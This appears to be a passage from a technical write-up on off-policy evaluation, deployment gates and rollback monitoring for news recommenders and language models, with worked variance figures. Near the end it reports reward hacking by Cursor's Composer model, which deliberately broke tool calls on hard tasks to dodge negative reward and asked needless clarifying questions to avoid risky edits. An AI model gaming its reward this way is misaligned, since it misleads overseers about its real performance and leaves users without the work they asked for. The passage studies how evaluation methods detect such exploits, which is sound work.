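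The design has a serious flaw, however. The fixed formula makes no random choices, so we can't tell from the log whether the learned policy's choices are better where they differ from the formula's. For those choices, the doubly robust estimate has to rely on its reward model. Counting supporting records doesn't reveal this if the count includes records in which the learned policy agrees with the formula. Some random choice among low-risk notes would fix the problem.

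Iscan does not report that the learned policy was released. The system made the expected decision in 80% of 200 benchmark cases, both with and without the background learning. The slowest 5% of live cases took at least 852 milliseconds with background learning and 447 without it. The extra reporting caused most of this slowdown, which a gate based only on rewards would have missed.

A canary release is a small live test, and the size of the change it can detect depends on traffic. Detecting a fall in click rate from 5% to 4% takes about 2,900 visits to the new policy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real fall. If the new policy gets 1% of the traffic, a site with 1,000 visits per second reaches that number in about five minutes, while Complex would need more than a week. Detecting a fall to 4.75% takes about 47,000 visits. A short canary release can therefore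 catch a broken policy, but evidence that a working policy is slightly better still has to come from the log or a longer live test.

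## Monitoring after deployment and rolling back

A candidate that passed the gate can still do badly after deployment, because visitors' interests change or something breaks. The operator can watch for this by applying IPS to the new policy's log to estimate how the old policy would do on the same visits. If the old policy would now earn more, the operator can bring it back.

### The old policy as the candidate

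The deployed policy is now the logging policy, so its value is simply the average reward in the log. With $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy it replaced, the estimated gain from going back is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{back}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid x_k)}{p_k} - 1\right) r_k$$

Suppose the candidate deployed on the ten-story page departs from the default story on 30% of visits, and both policies explore on 20% of visits. Where the two policies agree, the bracket is zero. On the other 30%, the default story now appears with probability 0.02, while the old policy would have shown it with probability 0.82. The ratio of these probabilities is 41, so each click on the default story counts as 41 − 1 = 40. With 100,000 visits, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points.

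Suppose a fault halves the click rate of the stories the new policy prefers on those visits, from 5% to 2.5%. Rolling back would then gain 0.6 clicks per hundred visits. Detecting that difference takes about 83,000 visits, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real loss. Collecting that many visits takes a minute and a half at 1,000 visits per second, but more than two days at Complex. The fall would show up in the plain click rate after about 8,000 visits, but that rate also falls on slow news days. The reverse estimate compares both policies on the same visits, so it can show whether rolling back would help.

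This monitoring depends on continued exploration that covers the old policy's choices. If the operator switches exploration off after a successful deployment, the default story no longer appears in the 30% of visits where the policies differ, and IPS counts those visits as zero for the old policy. Its estimate drops to 3.5 clicks per hundred visits instead of the true 5. The faulty policy gets 4.25, so it looks 0.75 better than the old policy when it is 0.75 worse. At the deployment gate, missing overlap lowered the new policy's estimate, but here it lowers the old policy's estimate and prevents the alarm. The problem would show up in the old policy's average weight, which would be 0.7 instead of 1.

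The operator can also direct exploration toward the old policy. If half of the exploratory visits show the old policy's choice and the other half show a random story, the default story appears with probability 0.11 where the policies differ. Detecting the same fault then takes about 14,000 visits instead of 83,000. The site has to keep the old policy running, because the estimate uses its probabilities for every new visit.

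### The Decision Service's safeguards

Agarwal and colleagues built this kind of comparison into the Decision Service because the operators of every deployment had asked for real-time safeguards. The operator lists the policies to monitor, and a dashboard shows their running estimates. The researchers suggest rolling back a policy if it earns too much less than the previous best would have, or sending an alert when it starts to do worse than a reasonable baseline.

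The demonstration replayed a day of MSN traffic, during which a trained policy overtook the editors' ordering after 65,000 visits and finished 42% ahead. The demonstration also tracked two simple alternatives, one that always chose the second article in the editors' ranking and the other the third.

The estimates appeared within about ten seconds, but because MSN waits ten minutes for clicks, a live alarm would come at least ten minutes after a fault began. By then, at 1,000 visits per second, the system would have handled 600,000 visits and replaced the policy twice on its five-minute schedule. An alarm this slow is more useful for catching a fault that persists from one policy to the next, such as a broken feature, than for catching a single bad policy.

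Alerts based on these estimates were not yet in production when the paper appeared, though they were planned for several deployments. Microsoft later used similar estimates in Auto-Optimize, a preview feature of Personalizer that automatically changed the learning settings of a running system. It searched for better settings using roughly the last two weeks of data, and applied new ones if their estimated reward and the lower end of their 95% interval were both higher than those of the current settings.

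This is a weak test. If the two intervals are equally wide, the second condition adds nothing, and settings no better than the current ones pass half the time. The test is stricter when the current settings have the narrower interval, as they usually do. With the ten-story page's earlier standard errors of 0.28 and 0.07 points, an equally good alternative would pass about 6% of the time, but the best-looking of many alternatives would pass more often. Auto-Optimize also checked settings before applying them rather than monitoring them afterward. Customers could reapply earlier settings from a history of up to 24 runs.

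### How quickly a policy goes stale

In the MSN test by Agarwal and colleagues, a policy that wasn't updated got 73% as many clicks on its second day as a policy trained on that day's data, and 46% as many on its third. The comparison probably overstates the loss in live use, because a live policy can't train on a full day's data until the day is over, but the decline is still steep.

New articles and breaking news probably caused most of the drift, but changes inside the system can also cause it. MSN and Complex changed the business rules that apply after the policy chooses. TrackRevenue changed how it collected the click statistics that its old system used, and the team needed several weeks to reproduce them consistently.

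A saved policy also goes out of date, so an operator who restores yesterday's model in an emergency may lose a quarter of the clicks, which could be worse than the fault that prompted the rollback. The reverse estimate accounts for this because it evaluates the old policy on today's visits. A fallback that stays current, such as the editors' ordering, is often safer than an old model.

The IPS estimate used to gate deployment also goes out of date, because it reflects the period when the log was collected. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) try to estimate a policy's value for the coming week or month instead.

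### How much of the log to use

Using only recent records reduces the bias from drift but makes the estimate noisier. Suppose the ten-story page gets a million visits a day, and a candidate's lead over the baseline has been shrinking by half a point a day and has just reached zero. With 100,000 visits, the IPS estimate of the lead has a standard error of 0.28 points. Because the current lead is zero, the estimate's bias equals the average lead over the period the records cover.

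| Visits used | Average lead (points) | Standard error | Typical total error | Chance of passing a gate with a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (2.4 hours) | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 6% |
| 200,000 (4.8 hours) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 8% |
| 400,000 (9.6 hours) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 18% |
| 1 million (1 day) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 88% |
| 3 million (3 days) | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.75 | Nearly 100% |

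The window with the smallest total error is about 400,000 visits. In general, if one record has variance $\sigma^2$ and the lead changes by $g$ per visit, the best window is

$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{g^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

But a gate that used this window would pass the worthless candidate 18% of the time instead of 5%, so a gate needs a shorter window than an estimate does. For a site with Complex's traffic and the same daily drift, the best window would be about 42,000 visits, or a little over a day. The typical error would still be half a point, as large as the improvements the site is trying to detect.

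Instead of a fixed window, the operator can let old records fade gradually. The running estimate described earlier divides each correction by the number of records so far. Replacing that with a constant $\eta$ gives

$$\hat V_n = \hat V_{n-1} + \eta\,(w_n r_n - \hat V_{n-1})$$

With $\eta = 1/200{,}000$, this has the same bias and noise under steady drift as a window of 400,000 visits, and the program doesn't have to store the window.

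Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, warn that even a short window can make a confidence interval invalid. They use old records only to fit a reward model, then use that model in a doubly robust estimator that applies importance weights only to the new records. An outdated model then adds noise but no bias. They also use the new records to rescale the model's predictions, which helps if, for example, every click rate has fallen by a fifth. Rescaling introduces a bias that disappears as the log grows. The method assumes that the operator knows when the changes occurred. It would help little on the ten-story page, where even a perfect model barely reduces the noise.

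Shimizu and colleagues describe an earlier method that extrapolates instead, by estimating a policy's value in each past period and fitting a trend. In the example, a straight line through one day of records removes the bias but doubles the standard error to 0.18 points, so it is about as accurate as the best window. But if the lead had dropped from half a point to zero at midday and stayed there, a line fitted the same way would forecast a lead of about −0.9 points by the end of the next day.

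Their own estimator relies on repeating patterns. To predict next Saturday, it multiplies the weights of past Saturdays' records by seven and gives other days a weight of zero, then uses a reward model to adjust for differences between past Saturdays and the next one. Suppose a candidate leads by 0.5 points on weekdays and trails by 1 point at weekends. Its average lead over the week is 0.07 points, which hides the weekend loss. An estimate from Saturdays alone shows the loss, but it uses a seventh of the records, so its standard error is about 2.6 times as large. The method can't predict a change with no precedent in the log.

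### Averages that hide a recent fall

A monitor that runs continuously needs bounds that stay valid while the policy's value changes. The betting game described earlier assumes a fixed value. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the value changed abruptly at record 1,000, and the betting sequence then failed to cover it. The sceptic's wealth is a product that depends on each past value separately, so it can't test a claim about their average. The paper therefore constructs another confidence sequence from the running sum of the weighted rewards. With $V_i$ for the policy's value at record $i$, this sequence covers

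$$\bar V_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} V_i$$

at every $t$ with the stated probability. The values may change in any way, provided that contexts and rewards don't respond to the system's earlier choices. But the operator can no longer keep the highest lower bound seen so far, because the average may since have fallen below it.

The same construction can test whether the old policy would have been better than the deployed one on average since monitoring began. That average responds slowly to changes in performance. Suppose the deployed policy leads by half a percentage point for its first million visits and then trails by half a percentage point. Its average lead reaches zero only after another million visits. By then the site has lost 5,000 clicks, and the alarm comes later still. Waudby-Smith and colleagues' simulation shows a similar delay. One policy was temporarily better at several points,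 but its average first moved ahead at record 2,037, and the test detected this shortly afterwards.

Starting new monitoring sequences regularly shortens the delay in detecting a change. For example, the site could start one every hour, keep the earlier ones running, and give each a 24th of a 5% daily error rate. If the old policy's lead stays constant after the change, a betting sequence that starts just after the change needs roughly 240,000 visits to detect it, or about six hours at a million visits a day. Monitoring the average since deployment would take more than a day.

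### An allowance for the gap between log and deployment

*InvEvolve*, the 2026 system for restocking inventory, deals with drift before deployment by requiring a larger estimated gain. It replays each proposed rule on recorded demand and computes a lower bound on its gain over a reference rule. No importance weights are needed, because the replay can calculate the cost of any order once demand is known. The system then assumes that the gain in deployment differs from the gain in replay by at most an allowance $\xi$. When the bound holds,

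$$\text{gain in deployment} \;\ge\; \text{gain in replay} - \xi \;\ge\; \text{lower bound} - \xi$$

A rule is therefore eligible only if its lower bound is at least $\xi$. If no rule qualifies, the system uses the reference.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of $\xi$, which nobody can observe in advance. For the retail data, the paper proposes estimating it from earlier periods by comparing each rule's gain over 365 days with its gain over the following 30. The system uses the larger of two estimates: a high percentile of these past gaps, and a prediction of the gap based on signs of change, such as shifts in promotions. *InvEvolve* had lower costs than the best of five classical rules in 20 of 30 retail cases, with an average reduction of 9.2% in those 20. This result measures the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the allowance $\xi$ contributed.

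A news site could estimate an allowance from its past candidates, but IPS noise would inflate it. With 100,000 visits in each period, two estimates of the same unchanged gain differ by up to 0.78 points in 95% of cases, and an allowance that large would block a candidate with a true gain of half a point. With a million visits in each period, noise alone would still produce an allowance of about 0.25 points. The candidate would then need about 440,000 visits for an even chance of passing, instead of 110,000, and its lead could shrink while the site collected them. An allowance based on past gaps also doesn't cover a change larger than any the site has seen, so the operator still needs an alarm after deployment.

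## Decisions in sequence, and language models retrained from live use

Most of the methods so far assume that one choice doesn't affect the next. That assumption fails for a course of medical treatment and for a language model, which writes a reply one token at a time, each depending on the ones before. IPS remains unbiased if the analyst treats the whole sequence as one record, but its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

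### The weight of a whole sequence

At step $t$, the context $h_t$ now includes everything that has happened so far. The probability of a sequence is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The responses are equally likely under either policy once the choices are given, so they cancel. The importance weight of a sequence with $T$ steps is therefore

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

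Suppose each step offers two options. The logging policy picks each half the time, and the candidate picks one of them 66% of the time. The per-step weights are 1.32 and 0.68, and their mean square is 1.1. If this holds at every step regardless of what came before, the mean squares multiply as well.

| Steps | Mean squared weight | A million sequences are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 909,000 |
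| 10 | 2.6 | 386,000 |
| 50 | 117 | 8,500 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 73 |

In a typical 100-step sequence, the logging policy takes each option about 50 times, so the sequence's weight is about 0.005. The average weight is still 1, but only because rare sequences have very large weights.

The number of steps is partly the analyst's choice. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) divided intensive-care records of up to 80 hours into steps of one, two, four or eight hours. An 80-hour stay can therefore have anywhere from 10 to 80 steps, and they note that the longer product increases the variance. They capped the weight of a sequence with $H$ steps at $1.438^H$, which is 38 for 10 steps and about four trillion for 80. They also mixed each learned policy with 10% of the doctors' estimated policy to avoid weights of zero, so the resulting estimate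 describes the mixture rather than the learned policy.

### Using less of the product

A reward earned at step 3 can't depend on a choice made at step 4. *Per-step weighting* therefore multiplies each reward only by the weights up to that step:

$$\hat V_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_{i,t}\, r_{i,t}, \qquad \lambda_{i,t} = \prod_{s=1}^{t}\rho_{i,s}$$

Per-step weighting requires the log to record when each reward was earned. In the two-option example, suppose every step pays the same reward and the log has 10,000 sequences of 100 steps. The standard error is 117% of the true value with whole-sequence weights and 18% with per-step weights. If the only reward comes at the end, as when a programmer accepts or rejects a finished piece of code, the two methods give the same estimate.

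The sequential doubly robust estimator adds a model $\hat Q_t(h,a)$, which predicts the total reward from step $t$ onward if the candidate makes all the later choices. With $\lambda_0 = 1$, the contribution of one sequence is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\lambda_{t-1}\sum_a \pi(a \mid h_t)\,\hat Q_t(h_t,a) + \lambda_t\big(r_t - \hat Q_t(h_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

This estimator is unbiased under the same conditions as the single-step version, however poor the model is. In the example with constant rewards, a perfect model would remove all the noise. If the model is poor, the large products multiply its errors, so the analyst must assume the model is reasonably accurate to expect any benefit.

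*State-distribution weighting* avoids the product. It weights each reward by how often the candidate would reach that state and take that action, divided by how often the logging policy did. If a news site records only whether a reader subscribes, all histories that lead to the same state share a weight. The method assumes that the state contains everything in the past that affects the future. The analyst also has to estimate the ratio from data, even when the log contains every propensity, because the ratio depends on how the environment responds.

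### Estimating propensities that are already known

Zhou and colleagues explain why estimated propensities can give a less noisy answer than recorded ones in a large log. In a single-step problem, if an analyst estimates propensities by counting how often each action was taken, the IPS estimate equals a doubly robust estimate whose implicit reward model is the average reward for each action. Counting separately for each context gives a finer implicit model, even if the logging policy ignored the context.

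The same reasoning applies to sequences. Suppose the logging policy assigns a drug by coin toss at each step, but in one log, patients who had improved happened to get the drug more often. Propensities estimated from the patients' history will correct for this imbalance. Zhou and colleagues prove that using a longer history to estimate the propensities never increases the large-sample variance of whole-sequence or per-step weighting. It makes no difference to a doubly robust estimator with a correct model, and it makes state-distribution weighting worse, because the weights then depend on more of the past and become more like the product they were meant to replace.

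The upper limit they derive for the bias in small logs grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their simulations of a cart balancing a pole agreed with the theory. Longer histories generally made per-step weighting more accurate in large logs but increased its bias. When sequences are long and records are few, it is safer to use the recorded propensities.

### A reply as a sequence of choices

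A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It gives every possible next token a probability and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each token is therefore an action whose propensity the system can record, and the context is the user's request plus the text so far.

Exploration is built in, but the sequences are very long. If each step is again a choice between two equally likely options, a candidate that picks one of them 51.3% of the time instead of 50% halves the effective sample size over a 1,000-token reply. State-distribution weighting doesn't help, because the state is the entire text so far. No two histories lead to the same state, so the ratio is still the product of the per-token ratios.

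Researchers who train language models on slightly outdated data face the same problem, and most recent work concerns training. *VESPO* (2026) describes how small differences per token multiply until the variance makes ordinary importance weighting impractical. Scaling down the product of the per-token ratios for length introduces a bias, because a short reply and a long one can then get the same weight even though their true weights are very different. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the product only up to the current token, which keeps the training signal unbiased, as per-step weighting does. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) uses the effective sample size to judge outdated batches, since a few tokens that the old model rarely produced can dominate an update.

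A common shortcut is to weight each token only by its own ratio. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) points out that this corrects the choice of token but not the text that came before it, which still follows the old model. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of next tokens at position $t$, the remaining error in the estimated value is at most

$$2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_t \varepsilon_t\Big)^2$$

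where $A_{\max}$ limits how much better or worse than average any one choice can be. With $A_{\max} = 1$ and a difference of 0.0001 at each of 1,000 tokens, the limit is 0.02. With a difference of 0.001, it is 2, which is useless for a reward between 0 and 1. A training method can tolerate some of this error because the next batch of data shows whether the model improved. A deployment gate needs a valid number before the model goes live.

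Even the recorded probabilities may be wrong, because companies often serve a model with one program and train it with another, and the two can calculate different probabilities for the same token. *Advantage Matching* (2026) found that the average weight of whole sequences deviated from 1 and attributed this to a mismatch between the trained model and the one that generated the text. That explanation is plausible, but an average below 1 can also occur by chance when rare sequences account for most of the total weight.

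### Scoring new replies instead of reweighting old ones

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested IPS on complete replies. They used five policies, one of them deliberately unhelpful, and 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. For most of the candidate policies, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log. Self-normalized IPS ranked 38% of policy pairs correctly, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

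One candidate was a clone of the logging model, so all its weights should have been 1, but its effective sample size was only 26% of the log. Landesberg and Narayan had calculated the probabilities by feeding the logged replies back through the models, a method they found unreliable. This result suggests that the weights can be unsafe to use even when successive versions of a model are very similar.

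Smoothing made the weights more even and raised the effective sample size above 80%, but ranking accuracy reached only 47%. The log still contained few replies of the kind the candidates would write. For candidates that differed meaningfully from the logging model, only 19% to 49% of logged replies fell in the region that would contain 90% of the candidate's own replies.

A company can run a new language model on yesterday's prompts without showing anyone the replies. A news publisher has no equivalent test, because it can't find out whether yesterday's visitor would have clicked on another story. The company still needs a way to score the replies. Landesberg and Narayan had a cheap model judge every reply and used a small set of expensive labels to correct the judge's scores. This method ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 94.1% when they added importance-weighted log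 data, so the log data did not improve the ranking.

The judge is a reward model and can fail in the same ways as other reward models. After correction on ordinary replies, it still overrated the unhelpful policy by 0.31. Checking a few of that policy's replies against expensive labels revealed the error. Those labels came from GPT-5 rather than from users, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can imitate a better one, but it does not show that either predicts what users want.

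Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, combine new replies with human ratings of an older model's replies. Their method converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then gives more weight to the old replies that resemble the new ones. With $\hat g$ for the judge's score and $g$ for the human rating, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\text{new reply}_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(g_i - \hat g(\text{old reply}_i)\big)$$

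The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and depend on similarity of meaning instead of token probabilities. The table shows the average error in each model's estimated win rate against other models, using one of the two methods for combining several small judges.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
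| Judges with an unweighted correction | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 |
| Weighting by meaning | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 |
| One large judge, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.159 |

The comparison puts IPS at a disadvantage because the models' token probabilities weren't available, so Xiang and colleagues had to estimate the weights with a classifier. Their own method assumes that the judges make similar errors on replies with similar meanings. This is reasonable for conversation but risky for code, where one wrong character can break a program that otherwise looks the same.

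Neither study covers conversations in which the user's next message depends on the model's reply. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) addresses longer tasks by training a simulator on logged sequences and running the candidate inside it. This avoids importance weights, but the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator.

### Cursor's live retraining

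Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, retrained two of them on its users' reactions. At the end of November 2026, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor had become Grok Build. The editor kept the software that lets the model read files and run commands.

The smaller model, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $q$, showing a suggestion earns on average

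$$0.75q - 0.25(1-q) = q - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Multiplying the two changes gives about 1% more accepted suggestions in total, so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

The training method uses the current model's choices to estimate how to change the model, and the estimate is unbiased only for that model. Once the model changes, Cursor needs new data. Rolling out a new version of Tab and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

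Cursor's larger model, Composer, carries out programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains it in a cycle of about five hours. Daily Dose of DS dates the post to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs the new version on several test suites, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. Because the cycle is short, the training data come entirely or almost entirely from the model being trained, so the importance weights stay close to 1 and there is little to correct.

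At this pace, a two-week A/B test would span 67 versions. Cursor did run A/B tests on Composer 1.5, in which the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and replies came 10.3% faster. Cursor gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals.

### What a test suite and an IPS gate can each detect

A test suite runs the new model itself, so it doesn't depend on the old model having behaved the same way. If an update breaks the model's ability to edit a certain kind of file, a task that uses such a file will reveal the fault. An IPS gate would reveal it only if the old model had sometimes made the same mistake. But a test suite doesn't include real users, whom Cursor considers much harder to simulate than the computer the model works on. An IPS gate uses real users' reactions, though only to replies that the old model gave.

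Scores on a suite are also noisy. If a suite has 500 tasks and two versions get different results on a tenth of them, the standard error of the difference in their scores is 1.4 percentage points. The suite then has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 3.5 points at a 5% false-alarm rate. With four or five releases a day, smaller losses could add up undetected.

The two reward exploits that Cursor reported would affect the methods differently. In one, Cursor had discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, such as a failed attempt to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

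Suppose 80% of tasks are easy and earn a reward of 1, while the rest are hard and earn −1. An honest model averages 0.6. A model that breaks its tool call on every hard task averages 1 on the remaining records, although no user is better off. If the old model never made broken calls, IPS on its log would estimate the new model's value at 0.8, which is also too high. The average weight would be 0.8 instead of 1, which would be a warning unless the weights were too noisy to read. Self-normalizing would remove the warning and give an estimate of 1. A test suite would detect the exploit if it counted broken calls as failures.

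In the other exploit, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the code it wrote. The share of replies containing edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed through monitoring and changed the reward. IPS could not have exposed this by estimating the original reward, because asking questions did increase that reward. The operator would need a second reward, such as 1 for an edit and 0 for none, with a minimum that every candidate must reach. A test suite would help if its tasks could be completed only by editing code.

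### Choices small enough for IPS

Whole replies are usually too long for IPS, but it can suit many other decisions around a language model, such as an operator's choice among a few instructions to put before the user's request, a few models, or a few settings. Landesberg and Narayan expect off-policy evaluation to still work for choices between tools, for short outputs, and for very similar models.

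Suppose the system picks an instruction $c$ with recorded probability $p$, and the model $m$ then writes the reply $y$. A candidate that changes only how the system picks the instruction gives the record a weight of

$$\frac{\pi(c \mid x)}{p}\cdot\frac{\prod_t m(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\prod_t m(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})} = \frac{\pi(c \mid x)}{p}$$

The token probabilities cancel, so nobody has to calculate them, and a 1,000-token reply adds no more variance than a headline. The probabilities cancel only if the logging policy and the policy being evaluated use the same model. If the operator retrains the model every five hours, an older log shows how well each instruction worked with an earlier version of the model.

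With four instructions and 20% exploration, each instruction has at least a 5% chance of being chosen. Suppose users accept 30% of replies, and the candidate departs from the default instruction on 30% of requests. Detecting a one-point improvement over a known baseline then takes about 120,000 requests, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A service with Tab's traffic receives that many requests in half a minute, while a company assistant with 5,000 requests a day needs over three weeks.

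The operator should pick the instruction once, at the start of each conversation, and score the whole conversation as one record. If the system picks again at each of ten turns, the mean squared weight rises from 6.8 to about 220 million.

Some thresholds can be evaluated with little exploration. According to Cursor's account of Tab, a 2022 analysis found that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, hid suggestions whose predicted score was below 15%. A log collected with that threshold can be used to evaluate a threshold of 25%, because it already contains the outcomes of suggestions scoring above 25%, just as Azure's ten-minute waits covered every shorter wait. To evaluate a threshold of 10%, the system would have to show some of the suggestions scoring between 10% and 15%, which it normally hides.

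Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, evaluated policies for a live health coach. At each turn, the coach could search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and could reply briefly or in detail. Seven students rated 280 of its replies. The policy that always used a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.524. The policy that never used one scored 0.044, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.198.

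This is weak evidence for using tools. The intervals overlap, and without the combined score's weights for different users, never using a tool scored higher on both tool outcomes and satisfaction. The system also hadn't logged its propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them afterward. Their breakdown by user type suggests that constant tool use harmed people with low health literacy and high confidence, but with seven students in four groups, each group averaged fewer than two. They evaluate single turns and don't claim to measure the value of a whole conversation.

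The problem of large weights returns when there are many possible instructions. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) uses logged user feedback to train a policy that chooses among them. It bases the policy's updates on the sentences the model produced rather than on the instructions alone, so feedback on one instruction can also inform updates for others that lead to similar sentences.

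Routing, which means choosing which model answers a request, suits IPS better because there are few options. *OrcaRouter* (2026) treats each request as a context and each model as an action, with a reward that combines quality, cost and operational penalties. It first learns from data in which every model answered every request. After deployment, it can stay fixed or keep learning from the answers of the models it chooses. The operator can add models between intervals, but a new model, like a new story, must receive some randomly assigned requests before IPS can evaluate a policy that uses it.

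*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) trains a router using only the chosen model's result, although its test data include scores and costs for every model. An analyst can also use such data to check an IPS gate directly, by hiding all but one randomly chosen result for each request, estimating a candidate router's value from the remaining results, and comparing the estimate with the true value.
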